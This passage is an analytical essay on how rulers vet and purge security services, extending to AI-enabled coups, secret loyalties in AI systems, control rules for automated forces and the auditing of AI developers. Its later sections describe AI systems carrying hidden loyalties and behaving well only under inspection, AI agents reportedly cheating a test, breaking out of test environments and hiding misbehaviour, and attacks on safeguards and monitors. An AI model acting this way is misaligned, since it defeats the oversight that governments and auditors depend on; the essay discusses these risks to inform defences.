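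Other rulers have lost power within hours of trying to remove a dangerous subordinate. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) gives several examples. Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, waited until his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, was abroad before dismissing him in 1999, but the army still took over within 17 hours.

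Sudduth's model explains why a ruler might get away with a purge. The ruler chooses how hard to purge, c, and the officers then decide whether to strike at once or wait. An immediate coup succeeds with probability p₁. If they wait, their chance would have been p₂ without a purge, but the purge cuts it to p₂/(1 + c). They tolerate the purge as long as waiting is no worse than striking now, which means

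c ≤ p₂/p₁ − 1

Suppose a coup would succeed 20% of the time today, because the officers are disorganised, and 50% of the time next year. The ruler can set c at 1.5, lowering next year's chance to 20%, without giving the officers a reason to strike early. If today's chance were 40%, he could raise c only to 0.25 without giving them a reason to strike early. If the officers were stronger today than they would be next year, they would strike whether he purged or not. We would therefore expect rulers to purge when the danger of a coup is temporarily low, although the usual view is that they purge because it is high.

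Sudduth used news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 to record when they removed potentially disloyal officers or security ministers. Purges happened in 320 of 3,200 yearly observations. Leaders who had taken power in a coup faced a low risk of being overthrown at first, because the coup had shown that enough armed men supported them to make rivals hesitate. These leaders purged most in their early years. Leaders who had come to power by other means faced a higher risk at the start, and purged least then. Overall, purges were more likely when the estimated chance of a successful coup was below the country's usual level.

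The result qualifies Albrecht's finding that plotters often strike soon after a change of power, since the danger may depend on how the ruler came to power. However, Sudduth estimates coup risk with a statistical model, and new rulers may look safe partly because they are already purging. The data also group security chiefs with generals. Sudduth's doctoral thesis, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (written under an earlier name, as Koga 2013), adds that a failed coup gives a ruler a similar opportunity to purge, because it shows how many people stayed loyal.

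A vetting chief probably fits the model if p₁ includes what he could do on the day he learns of his dismissal. Stalin reduced p₁ by moving his vetting chiefs to harmless ministries before arresting them. Saudi Arabia's rulers moved more slowly against Muhammad bin Nayef, who had run the interior ministry and its security forces. They removed him as interior minister and crown prince in 2017 and arrested him in March 2020. *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, notes that executing him would have alarmed the royal family, but that purged rivals who stay out of prison may cause the ruler trouble later.

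Sudduth's March 2026 article for War on the Rocks reports that military purges in the previous three years reduce the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13%. Sudduth also writes that officers who have seen competent colleagues purged tell the leader what he wants to hear. A vetting service whose officers do this is no use as a source of warnings.

### A party organ above the service

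Stalin's successors had all feared his police, and after 1953 communist parties tried to bring their own services under control. Of the agencies Thomson lists in six Central and Eastern European states, five had a ministry or authority of their own when Stalin died. By 1957 all five had lost it, usually to the interior ministry, and only East Germany's Stasi got it back. The agencies had been similar in size, and none had more than 1.4 officers per thousand citizens. Their sizes diverged widely afterwards, so demoting the police did not limit their growth to the same extent everywhere.

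In the Soviet Union the party chose the KGB's leaders and, by most accounts, barred the service from collecting compromising material on senior party officials. This protected the leadership from another Beria, but it also meant the KGB was not supposed to watch the people best placed to remove Khrushchev in 1964. Semichastny, the KGB chairman who helped them, had made his career in the party's youth organisation and had patrons in the leadership. Party control had made the service loyal to the party's leaders as a group, so it did little to protect Khrushchev once they turned against him.

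A party organ can also become a power base. In China the political-legal committee supervises the police, courts and prosecutors for the Communist Party. Zhou Yongkang chaired it from 2007 to 2012, while the security services' resources were growing. After Xi Jinping had him arrested, a court sentenced him in 2015 to life imprisonment for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets. The committee has survived, although Thomson describes the National Security Commission, which Xi leads, as its replacement. In 2022 the party appointed Chen Wenqing, who had been running the Ministry of State Security, to chair the committee, so someone from one of the security services was again supervising all of them.

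Xi has had more trouble with the army. The military's Political Work Department, a party organ, vets senior officers for promotion and oversees political instruction. It belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and which Xi chairs. Admiral Miao Hua ran the department until 28 November 2024, when the defence ministry announced that he was suspended and under investigation, according to Brookings' *Thoughts on the political demise of Miao Hua*. Observador's *China destitui almirante Miao Hua de órgão de direção das forças armadas* (2025) reports that the legislature removed him from the commission in June 2025.

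On 17 October 2025 the ministry announced the expulsion of nine generals and admirals from the party and the military, including Miao and He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission. According to Tang's *Cronyism and Failed Promotions* (2025), the case centred on abuses in the promotion system. Many of the nine had served together in the Eastern Theater Command area and the former 31st Group Army, and Tang concludes that they formed an improper network around He Weidong and Miao. The 31st was based in Fujian, where Xi had spent much of his career, so he may have known some of them well.

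If these accounts are right, the Political Work Department under Miao was a captured vetting body. The public evidence is thin. SinoInsider (2025), a consultancy, infers from the official wording that Xi saw the nine as a political clique. ORCA's *From Loyalty to Liability* argues that Miao was more likely involved in selling posts. A department that sells promotions to anyone who can pay is corrupt, but it does not necessarily choose officers for their loyalty to its chief. By mid-August 2026 the authorities had still not published a verdict on Miao (陳 2026, *解放軍反腐越燒越大！苗華遭查後 47名上將接連落馬或失蹤*).

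Miao's fall cast doubt on the officers he had helped to promote, who were now running the army. The purge continued in January 2026, when the ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the commission's joint staff. Five of the six officers who had joined Xi on the commission in 2022 had now fallen. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, the Washington think tank CSIS counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022 and another 65 officers missing or possibly purged. Jiang (2026), in *China gives suspended death sentences to two former defense ministers*, reports that a military court convicted Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu of bribery on 7 May, and that the purges have touched 52% of top leadership positions, counting a position each time it was purged. On 31 July Xi was still urging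 the party's leaders to deepen the fight against corruption in the military, according to Reuters' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft, influence peddling* (2026).

Zhang Shengmin, the new vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, was the only general left on it beside Xi. According to The Strategist's *Xi’s latest moves show corruption is still a big military problem*, he previously headed the military's discipline inspection commission, where he oversaw the purge of many senior officers. He may well be honest, but if he isn't, Xi has even fewer people who could tell him.

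New rules for political officers also followed. The Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* says the rules stress better personnel management and treat improper personal relationships as a main obstacle to it. Such rules depend on whoever enforces them, in this case the same hierarchy.

Sudduth's theory suggests that Xi could remove so many generals because the army was in no position to resist. China Leadership Monitor argues that even Xi, at the height of his power, has not achieved the party's "absolute leadership" over the army. Both can be true, because Xi seems able to dismiss officers safely but unable to tell beforehand whom to appoint. He had promoted many of the men he later purged.

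### People with few other prospects

A ruler can also try to staff a service with people who need the job. The best evidence comes from Argentina's last dictatorship, whose main secret police unit was the army's Intelligence Battalion 601. Scharpf and Gläßel's *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* uses career records to compare all 4,287 officers in the recruitment pool, 152 of whom served in the battalion between 1975 and 1983, by rank in their graduating class at the military academy.

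The Argentine army either promoted officers or retired them early, and poor grades were a lasting handicap. Officers who graduated at the bottom of their class were less likely to get the advanced training that led to high rank and more likely to leave as mid-level officers. The battalion's work included kidnapping and torture, which officers with good prospects had reason to avoid, so a weak officer could show his zeal by doing it. An average infantry officer who graduated top of his class had about a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion, compared with about 9% for one who graduated at the bottom. Many who served there returned to the regular army after about three years, and some got the advanced training they had missed.

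Scharpf and Gläßel argue that regimes accept officers who ranked low in their class because career pressure makes them obedient. Their commanders, who may have joined for the same reason, also do not want to be outshone. The data are better evidence of who joined than of why the regime accepted them. Class rank explains only a small part of the choice, since about nine in ten of the lowest-ranked infantry officers never served in the battalion.

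This dependence ties an officer to whoever controls promotions, who may not be the head of state. Battalion 601 reported to the junta and the army command. In December 1981 the army commander, Leopoldo Galtieri, pushed aside the president, Roberto Viola, and became president himself. Viola could hardly have expected protection from officers whose careers depended on Galtieri. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports that the researchers' new book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, extends the argument to coups. Scharpf says there that the same career logic operates when leaders look for committed allies to overturn a system, so officers desperate for promotion are useful to plotters too.

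Dragu and Gieczewski examine how far dependence can go in their model of a security agent who can either spend his budget, B, on protecting the regime or keep it. Let d be the share of the agent's wealth that he would lose if the regime fell. For a fully competent agent, the amount he spends on protection is

S = B/2 − (1 − d)/(2d)

or nothing, if this is negative. Suppose the budget is half of the regime's resources, so B is 0.5. An agent who would lose half his wealth spends nothing on protection. One who would lose four-fifths spends a quarter of the budget, and one who would lose everything still spends only half. He protects the regime in order to keep what he has diverted, so he would have nothing to protect if he diverted nothing.

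Shared guilt, which tied Iraq's secret policemen to Saddam Hussein, also gives an officer more to lose if the regime falls. Judging by the formula, this increases effort but never produces full effort. Dependence on the regime may also fail to secure loyalty when the regime looks finished. Dragu and Gieczewski recount that on 8 October 1989 Erich Honecker and Erich Mielke ordered the Stasi to begin mass arrests under a prepared emergency plan, and local offices ignored the order. Few people had more to lose from the end of East Germany than Stasi officers, but an officer who expects the regime to fall has little reason to commit further crimes for it.

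### Reasons, appeals and oversight

All these methods leave the ruler as the final judge of his screeners. Legal methods involve other people. They separate investigators from decision-makers, require reasons for a refusal, and let the candidate appeal outside the service. The Soviet clearance system, by contrast, forbade anyone to tell a rejected candidate that the KGB had refused him.

The United States has one of the more developed systems of vetting and appeal. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates candidates for most federal agencies, and trained adjudicators then apply thirteen published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, debt and drinking. A 1995 executive order gives a person who loses a clearance a written explanation, access to much of the file, and the right to reply and to appear in person. The person can also appeal to a panel of at least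 three people, two of whom must come from outside the security field. The head of an agency can withhold these procedures by certifying that they would damage national security.

Employees of private contractors can get a hearing before an administrative judge, a right that grew out of *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). In that case the Supreme Court sided with an aeronautical engineer who had lost his clearance and his job on the word of people he could not question. It held that neither the president nor Congress had clearly authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded with an order that gave contractors' employees a hearing and a limited right to cross-examine witnesses.

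Appeals make it harder for a captured vetting body to reject its rivals, because it must give a written reason that outsiders will read. They don't stop it from approving its allies, since people who are approved don't appeal. An inspector could check approvals. Suppose a service has put ten allies in sensitive posts, and an inspector recognises a bad approval half the time when he re-examines the file. If he checks a random 5% of all approvals, he has about a 22% chance of catching at least one ally. If he checks everyone in the sensitive posts, he has a 99.9% chance, provided that he can find evidence the service doesn't control.

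Parliaments can set up such checks and look for abuses themselves. In 1975 and 1976, a US Senate committee led by Frank Church documented how the FBI had used its files against political figures and activists. J. Edgar Hoover had directed the bureau for 48 years, until his death in 1972. In 1976 Congress limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. Term limits replace security chiefs more slowly and safely than Stalin's purges did.

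Members of Congress and federal judges do not need security clearances, because their office gives them access to secrets. Voters are therefore part of the final check on the screeners, as Hurwicz suggested. An overseer whom the service could refuse to clear would be much weaker, as Britain's rejection of Eric Kind for a watchdog post showed. However, most of the staff who help members of Congress read the files need clearances from the executive branch. In South Korea, where the 2026 reform requires regular reports to the National Assembly, the question of who grants clearance will also arise for anyone who is to see more than the reports.

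### Where American courts stop

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that served Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a security clearance because of old criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them, and past drinking problems. It then dismissed him because the job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not examine the reasons for the refusal.

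The majority reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about what a person might do, which outsiders are badly placed to second-guess. It also noted that the Navy may refuse a clearance whenever it is unsure, but an employer must prove its case when a dismissal is reviewed. If the board applied its usual standard, people the Navy had doubts about would get access to secrets. The board could still check whether the Navy had actually denied the clearance and had followed its procedures. The Court added that courts are reluctant to intrude in national security matters unless Congress has provided otherwise, which left Congress free to create a review.

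The ruling helps protect against coups. If judges could order a service to clear a colonel it distrusted, a plotter with allies among the judges would have another way into the palace guard. But the same rule also protects a captured vetting body, because from outside its judgements look the same as those of any other.

Lower courts have allowed a few challenges. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington let an FBI employee sue over a security investigation only if the colleagues who reported him had acted out of discrimination or retaliation and knew their information was false. The ruling distinguishes the person who supplies information from the person who decides on it. It covers knowingly false reports, one of the easiest ways to corrupt vetting, but proving what an informant knew is very hard. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the same court refused to hear an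 FBI employee's constitutional challenge to the reasons for revoking his clearance.

The revocations since January 2025 have tested these limits in a new way, because the president made them himself. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the clearances of about fifty former officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. In the following months he ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by lawyers at several firms that had opposed him or employed his opponents. Four of the firms sued, and in May and June 2025 four federal trial judges struck down the orders against them. Judge Beryl Howell, who ruled first, rejected the argument that *Egan* put the clearance suspensions beyond review, because the order against the firm Perkins Coie had treated all its lawyers alike without judging whether each one could keep a secret.

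Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, brought a closer case, because Trump had named him personally in a memorandum of March 2025. In December Judge Amir Ali found that Zaid was likely to succeed in showing that the revocation of his clearance was unlawful, and barred the government from applying the memorandum to him. Agencies could still revoke his clearance for independent reasons through their normal process. Ali could rule on a revocation that had skipped that process without deciding whether Zaid should be trusted with secrets. The government appealed against the rulings for the firms and for Zaid.

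Inside the executive branch, a law protects whistleblowers from losing their clearances in retaliation, and inspectors general review their complaints. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

Timing limits the courts as much as doctrine does. Perkins Coie waited eight weeks for its final ruling and Zaid nine months for a preliminary one, which is quick for litigation, but Yoon's attempted self-coup lasted six hours. A president who used clearances to remove the officers likely to refuse an unlawful order would need them gone for only one night, so a judgment in their favour the following year would come too late to stop the coup.

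## Who certifies the certifiers when a few people run automated state functions

Coups and self-coups have always needed people who could refuse to take part. Yoon's soldiers reached the National Assembly in 2024, but few seemed eager to drag lawmakers out of it. In 1991, the KGB's special forces declined to storm the building where Yeltsin was. Rulers vet officers partly to learn in advance who would refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, that capable AI could make most of those people unnecessary.

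### Machines in place of accomplices

Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers. Any of them may refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly, so he has to pay them, frighten them or give them a reason they can accept. Forethought describes three ways AI could free a leader from relying on them.

A head of state could have AI systems that openly obey him. In one Forethought scenario, an army that feels threatened by a rival power hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without deciding which comes first. Nobody has planned a coup, but the robots will carry out some illegal orders.

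Someone seeking power could also rely on a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. Suppose he has replaced most of his engineers with obedient AI systems. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Eventually, some of these systems control weapons for the army. The army will test the weapons before buying them, but by then the loyalty may be several generations old, and a system that has it can try hard to pass the tests.

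Finally, a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself. If its AI were much better at hacking than anyone else's, the group could break into the army's autonomous weapons. Many of those weapons may have the same flaws if one company's AI designed them. The group could also design and build its own weapons without hiring workers who might report it.

A plotter would not need to control every machine. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained why to Filan, drawing on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers facing a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side without killing one another, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that the army already supports them, which may come true if nobody contradicts it. Davidson thinks a secretly loyal 10% of an automated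 army could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designers may well make inaction the default, because an inactive robot can't shoot the wrong people, but that default would help whoever moved first.

### What governments have automated so far

All three routes need AI far more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published its argument in April 2025, with systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years, though there was broad disagreement. Obedient robots and secretly loyal ones also matter only once governments and armies deploy them.

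Governments have automated much more modest functions. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the expansion of America.gov, a website where an AI chatbot helps people find federal services. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year. It excludes tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies, and each agency keeps its own records and its authority to decide cases. Someone who corrupted the chatbot could mislead many citizens but couldn't use it to arrest anyone. Forethought wrote in 2025 that military AI systems only followed instructions, and that human operators were responsible for staying within the law.

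The technology has moved closer to Forethought's assumptions. In 2025 Forethought judged that an AI system trained to deceive its users did so crudely, and that slipping a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult. The October 2026 *Updates* from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, describes AIs as starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how AI agents at OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Models made by its competitor Anthropic left supposedly sealed test environments and got into the systems of outside organisations. Both incidents are evidence that AI can hack without anyone intending it to, but not that it has secret loyalties, since nobody has reported that the systems were secretly serving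 anyone.

### Twelve operators and their certifier

No state is known to run its security forces with a handful of operators, so this example is invented. A government automates the police who guard its capital. Twelve operators control the system, which acts on an order from any two of them. Each operator has a 5% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. The chance that none is disloyal is 0.95¹², or 54%, and the chance that exactly one is disloyal is 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹, or 34%. That leaves a chance of about 12% that at least two are disloyal, and two are enough to take over the force.

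A captured certifier can turn this 12% chance into a certainty by putting two allies on the twelve-person roster of operators. That takes less interference than in the earlier example of an army with 1,000 promotions a year, where a captured vetting body had to reject 20 candidates to get its allies into the posts that mattered.

The government could require more signatures. It could also divide the operators into six fixed pairs and set the system to carry out a command only when both members of a pair sign it. The table is based on the assumption that someone other than the certifier draws the pairs by lot.

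| Who can give an order | Chance of enough disloyal operators if all are honestly vetted | If the certifier places two allies | If the certifier picks all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Any three | 2% | 40% | 100% |
| Any four | 0.2% | 9% | 100% |
| Both members of one fixed pair | 1.5% | 19% | 100% |

Requiring more signatures helps against a certifier that can place only a couple of people, but no rule helps if it can place all the signatories. Each extra signature also slows the force's response to a real attack. Always pairing the same two people gives them time to become friends or accomplices.

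The 12% figure is probably too high for honestly vetted operators. If exactly two of the twelve are disloyal and neither knows about the other, one who risks approaching a colleague at random has only a one in eleven chance of picking the other, whereas a captured certifier can introduce them.

A roster of twelve also makes honest vetting easier. Investigators can spend months on each person, and if that lowers the chance of disloyalty from 5% to 1%, the chance of two or more disloyal operators falls from 12% to 0.6%. The government could also require unanimous approval from three vetting bodies. That rule would reject too many loyal candidates to be practical for a whole army, but about 16 loyal candidates would be enough to fill twelve posts. The nearest existing model is probably the Personnel Reliability Program, under which the US armed forces keep assessing people with nuclear weapons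 duties after certifying them and can suspend anyone who seems unreliable.

The power to suspend operators is also useful to a plotter, however. If two disloyal operators order the drones to surround parliament, the other ten may countermand the order. A certifier who is part of the plot could suspend those ten the same evening, on the pretext of a security alert, and nobody would be left to countermand it. In a self-coup, the president could order the suspensions himself. A safer rule would let a certifier act alone to suspend one or two people, but require the agreement of somebody outside the executive to suspend more.

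### Operators, engineers and the shift of power

Whoever certifies the few people who run automated state functions may become more powerful than any vetting service has been over an army. Montesinos had to place his protégés in dozens of commands over several years, and he still depended on their soldiers to obey them. A certifier of operators decides who fills the only posts where a refusal could stop an order, because the machines won't hesitate as soldiers do.

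The vetting service would lose some of its other sources of power, though. An army's vetting service has influence over thousands of officers because they hope for promotion and know they will be vetted again. Once automation has abolished most of those careers, few people have reason to fear the service, and its files are about officers who no longer command anything.

Power could also shift from the operators to the people who train and update the system. Training determines how the system responds to orders, and an update can change that response overnight. Suppose three engineers can each install an update alone, and each has the same 5% chance of being disloyal. The chance that at least one is disloyal is 14%, higher than the 12% chance of at least two disloyal operators among twelve. Careful vetting of the control room would then miss the greater risk. If each update needed two of the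 three engineers, the chance of having enough disloyal engineers to install one would drop below 1%.

Vetting the engineers wouldn't fully solve this either. Checks on an engineer's debts, friends and foreign relatives can reveal something about him, but not what his code does. In Forethought's scenarios of secret loyalty, AI systems have taken over much of the work, so there may be no engineer to interview. The person with the most influence is the head of the company, who usually isn't a candidate for any post the service screens.

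I expect whoever certifies the operators to gain power only where the system does exactly what its operators order and rarely changes. Where a company updates the system every few weeks, power will tend to go to whoever can change it or declare it safe. A vetting service may then recover some influence by screening those people. The auditors of a military AI system will probably need security clearances, and a service that can refuse those clearances can choose its own overseers, much as MI5 kept Eric Kind out of Britain's intelligence watchdog.

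If a president acquires systems that obey him alone, the operators and the service that certifies them matter little, because nobody needs to find out which operators would refuse an order.

### When an AI does the vetting

A vetting service could also save a great deal of labour by using AI to read the files and write the page that reaches the ruler. The KGB ran its clearance checks mostly when somebody changed jobs, while an AI could reread everyone's file each night. Forethought warns more generally that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, and that cheap AI labour would let them expand surveillance or enforce laws selectively against opponents.

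Replacing vetting officers with software would remove witnesses. Several officials in South Korea's counterintelligence command told investigators about the alleged list of generals. If software had compiled the list, perhaps only Yeo and whoever set up the system would have known about it. The software might have left a complete log, which would be better evidence than a frightened official's memory, but only if someone outside the command had kept a copy.

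An inspector can test an AI vetter for bias by having it repeat its judgements, which he couldn't do with a human officer, who would remember the files. Suppose the system favours the friends of one general. The inspector takes the thirty files for the ten most sensitive posts, swaps the names and connections, and runs them again. If a colonel's rating drops when his file no longer links him to the general, the inspector has evidence of favouritism. The test would still miss a system that could recognise an inspection and rate files fairly during it. It would also miss fraud by whoever chose which informers' reports went into the files.

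If several vetting services bought their software from the same company, they would lose much of the benefit of checking one another. They might have separate informers and chiefs, but a hidden preference in the software would shape all their verdicts.

Rulers could depend on AI for reassurance as well as for files. Al-Bashir went to bed because one man had told him that the protest camp was under control. In one Forethought scenario, most of a country's military personnel take strategic advice from the same AI system because it is better than the others. A few officers with advanced hacking tools break into it and have it tell everyone that a coup has broad support and is already over. By deceiving so many soldiers at once, they produce the shift in expectations that Singh thinks decides coups.

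An AI could also vet other AIs. Forethought suggests that a head of state with exclusive access to powerful AI could ask it whether the army's systems were loyal enough to support a coup. Honest auditors may also need AI to examine systems too complex for people to understand. But if they use AI from the developer they are checking, it may have the same secret loyalty they are looking for. Forethought thinks this danger is greatest if one national project develops all the most advanced AI, since nobody outside it would know enough to build an independent tool.

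### Who audits the AI developers

A ministry that buys an AI system can't easily check it for a secret loyalty. Forethought recommends an alignment audit, which investigates whether a system has hidden objectives. The auditors should see the inside of the model (the trained program at the system's core), its training data and ideally the code that produced both, with a history of every change. The auditor then becomes a certifier, which raises the old questions of who appoints him, who pays him and who, if anyone, can dismiss him.

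In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same pledge on 12 September. Both companies had already welcomed outside testing, and OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it helps to validate the company's safety claims. The new pledges went further because they would let evaluators see how the companies work as well as test their products.

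Anthropic has done more to carry out its pledge. By 15 October six METR employees had company laptops, offices and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in a lower tier, has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

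UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared this access to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, the bank doesn't choose them, and they outnumber the six researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

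METR's independence depends partly on its funding. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies supply access and free use of their models. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its record is also encouraging. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that a section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, it criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic kept working with METR, which reviewed two sections of the company's next report in October and November.

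Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, Faculty, has much closer ties to it. Faculty is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they signed an agreement in December 2025. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter, also mentioned by Tom's Guide, that nobody should assess a company from the inside while doing other major business with it. A consultant who writes a harsh report might lose much larger contracts with the same company.

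OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, who gives the most detailed account in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. METR will study bad behaviour in one large training run, a narrower job than it had proposed. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

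Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. That is a real protection, but employees may still not talk freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, the dismissals give other employees a reason to be careful.

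If the aim is to prevent a coup, these audits mostly look for the wrong kind of disloyalty. Apollo asks whether a model could covertly work against its developer's intentions, but a model that secretly served OpenAI's chief executive, on his instructions, would be doing what the most powerful person at its developer intended. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR comes closer in its role at Anthropic, because it can report on the company's practices and so, in principle, on what its leaders do with their access.

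On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord commits the companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor or evaluator. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Crowell & Moring note that it leaves legislation for later.

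Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards themselves. The dangers named in the accord are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unintentionally. A model that broke into a ministry on the orders of the company's owner would be a different problem. The board committee might restrain him if he doesn't control the board.

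| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, if METR agrees | METR's donors | Anthropic, by ending the access |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no fee; no common rule for the others | OpenAI, by not renewing short agreements |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company decides | Each company; the government has no formal role |

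The arrangements are voluntary, which explains the last column. A company that ended one would get bad publicity, and METR could say why it had left, but no official could make the company take METR back.

Illinois's SB 315 makes safety audits a legal requirement, which the accord does not. Developers there can't simply drop them. But the requirement doesn't by itself stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Unless the state can reject an auditor, a developer can look for a lenient one.

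California has moved to oversee AI auditors themselves. The version of AB 1405 that lawmakers debated in 2025 would have created a register in which auditors enrol with a state agency and people can report an auditor's misconduct. Crowell & Moring wrote in October 2026 that California had just signed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. Under a register, the state still wouldn't appoint auditors, and their clients would still pay them. The register's value depends on whether the state can remove auditors who do bad work and whether anyone detects that work. Detection is hard because an audit that misses an AI system's secret loyalty looks the same as an audit of a system that has none.

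Company auditing is a more developed model. American companies choose and pay their auditors, but since 2002 a separate board has inspected the audit firms and can bar them from the work. The board gets most of its money from a levy on companies instead of fees that one client could withhold. A similar system for AI would need a law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent outside evaluation.

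The federal government has put four officials in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which is to coordinate policy and report within 120 days of 4 October. Two of them are the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the Office of Personnel Management, whose offices also set the government's standards for security clearances and employee suitability. The force doesn't approve AI auditors, but if its members were ever given that task, the same officials would be certifying both government employees and AI systems.

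Official status also doesn't guarantee access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026 and found a way around them after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute was publicly funded and OpenAI couldn't dismiss its auditors, but they still depended on the company for access to the model.

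Auditors with deep access become targets too. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anyone who wanted to plant a secret loyalty, or learn how auditors look for one, would have good reason to attack an auditor.

### Forethought's remedies and the objections

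Forethought recommends spreading control over military AI so that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, as they now command soldiers. Alternatively, a large group could act only on orders from several people, and a court could veto unlawful orders. The officers could again refuse orders, so a president would again have a reason to vet them for obedience.

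Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several independent developers, which is a form of counterbalancing. It acknowledges that this offers little protection if the suppliers all use the same company's AI to design their products. Davidson also suggests that control of 10% of forces could be enough for a coup. With five equal suppliers, one disloyal supplier would control 20%, so the other four suppliers' systems would need to resist a coup instead of waiting.

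Other remedies aim to stop anyone, including the most senior executives, from inserting a secret loyalty. Different teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review all the code. Developers should also compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and keep copies in several safe places. A fingerprint can expose later tampering but not a loyalty that was there when training ended. Testers should try to plant secret loyalties themselves to see whether the defences catch them. Two stress tests of this kind uncovered new vulnerabilities. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. In the other, a different METR employee worked with a colleague from Redwood Research to attack OpenAI's.

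Autonomous weapons should probably have an off-switch that people control and that works even if the AI doesn't behave as its designers expect. But a plotter could use the switch to disable the machines that would have defended the government, so whoever holds it also needs vetting.

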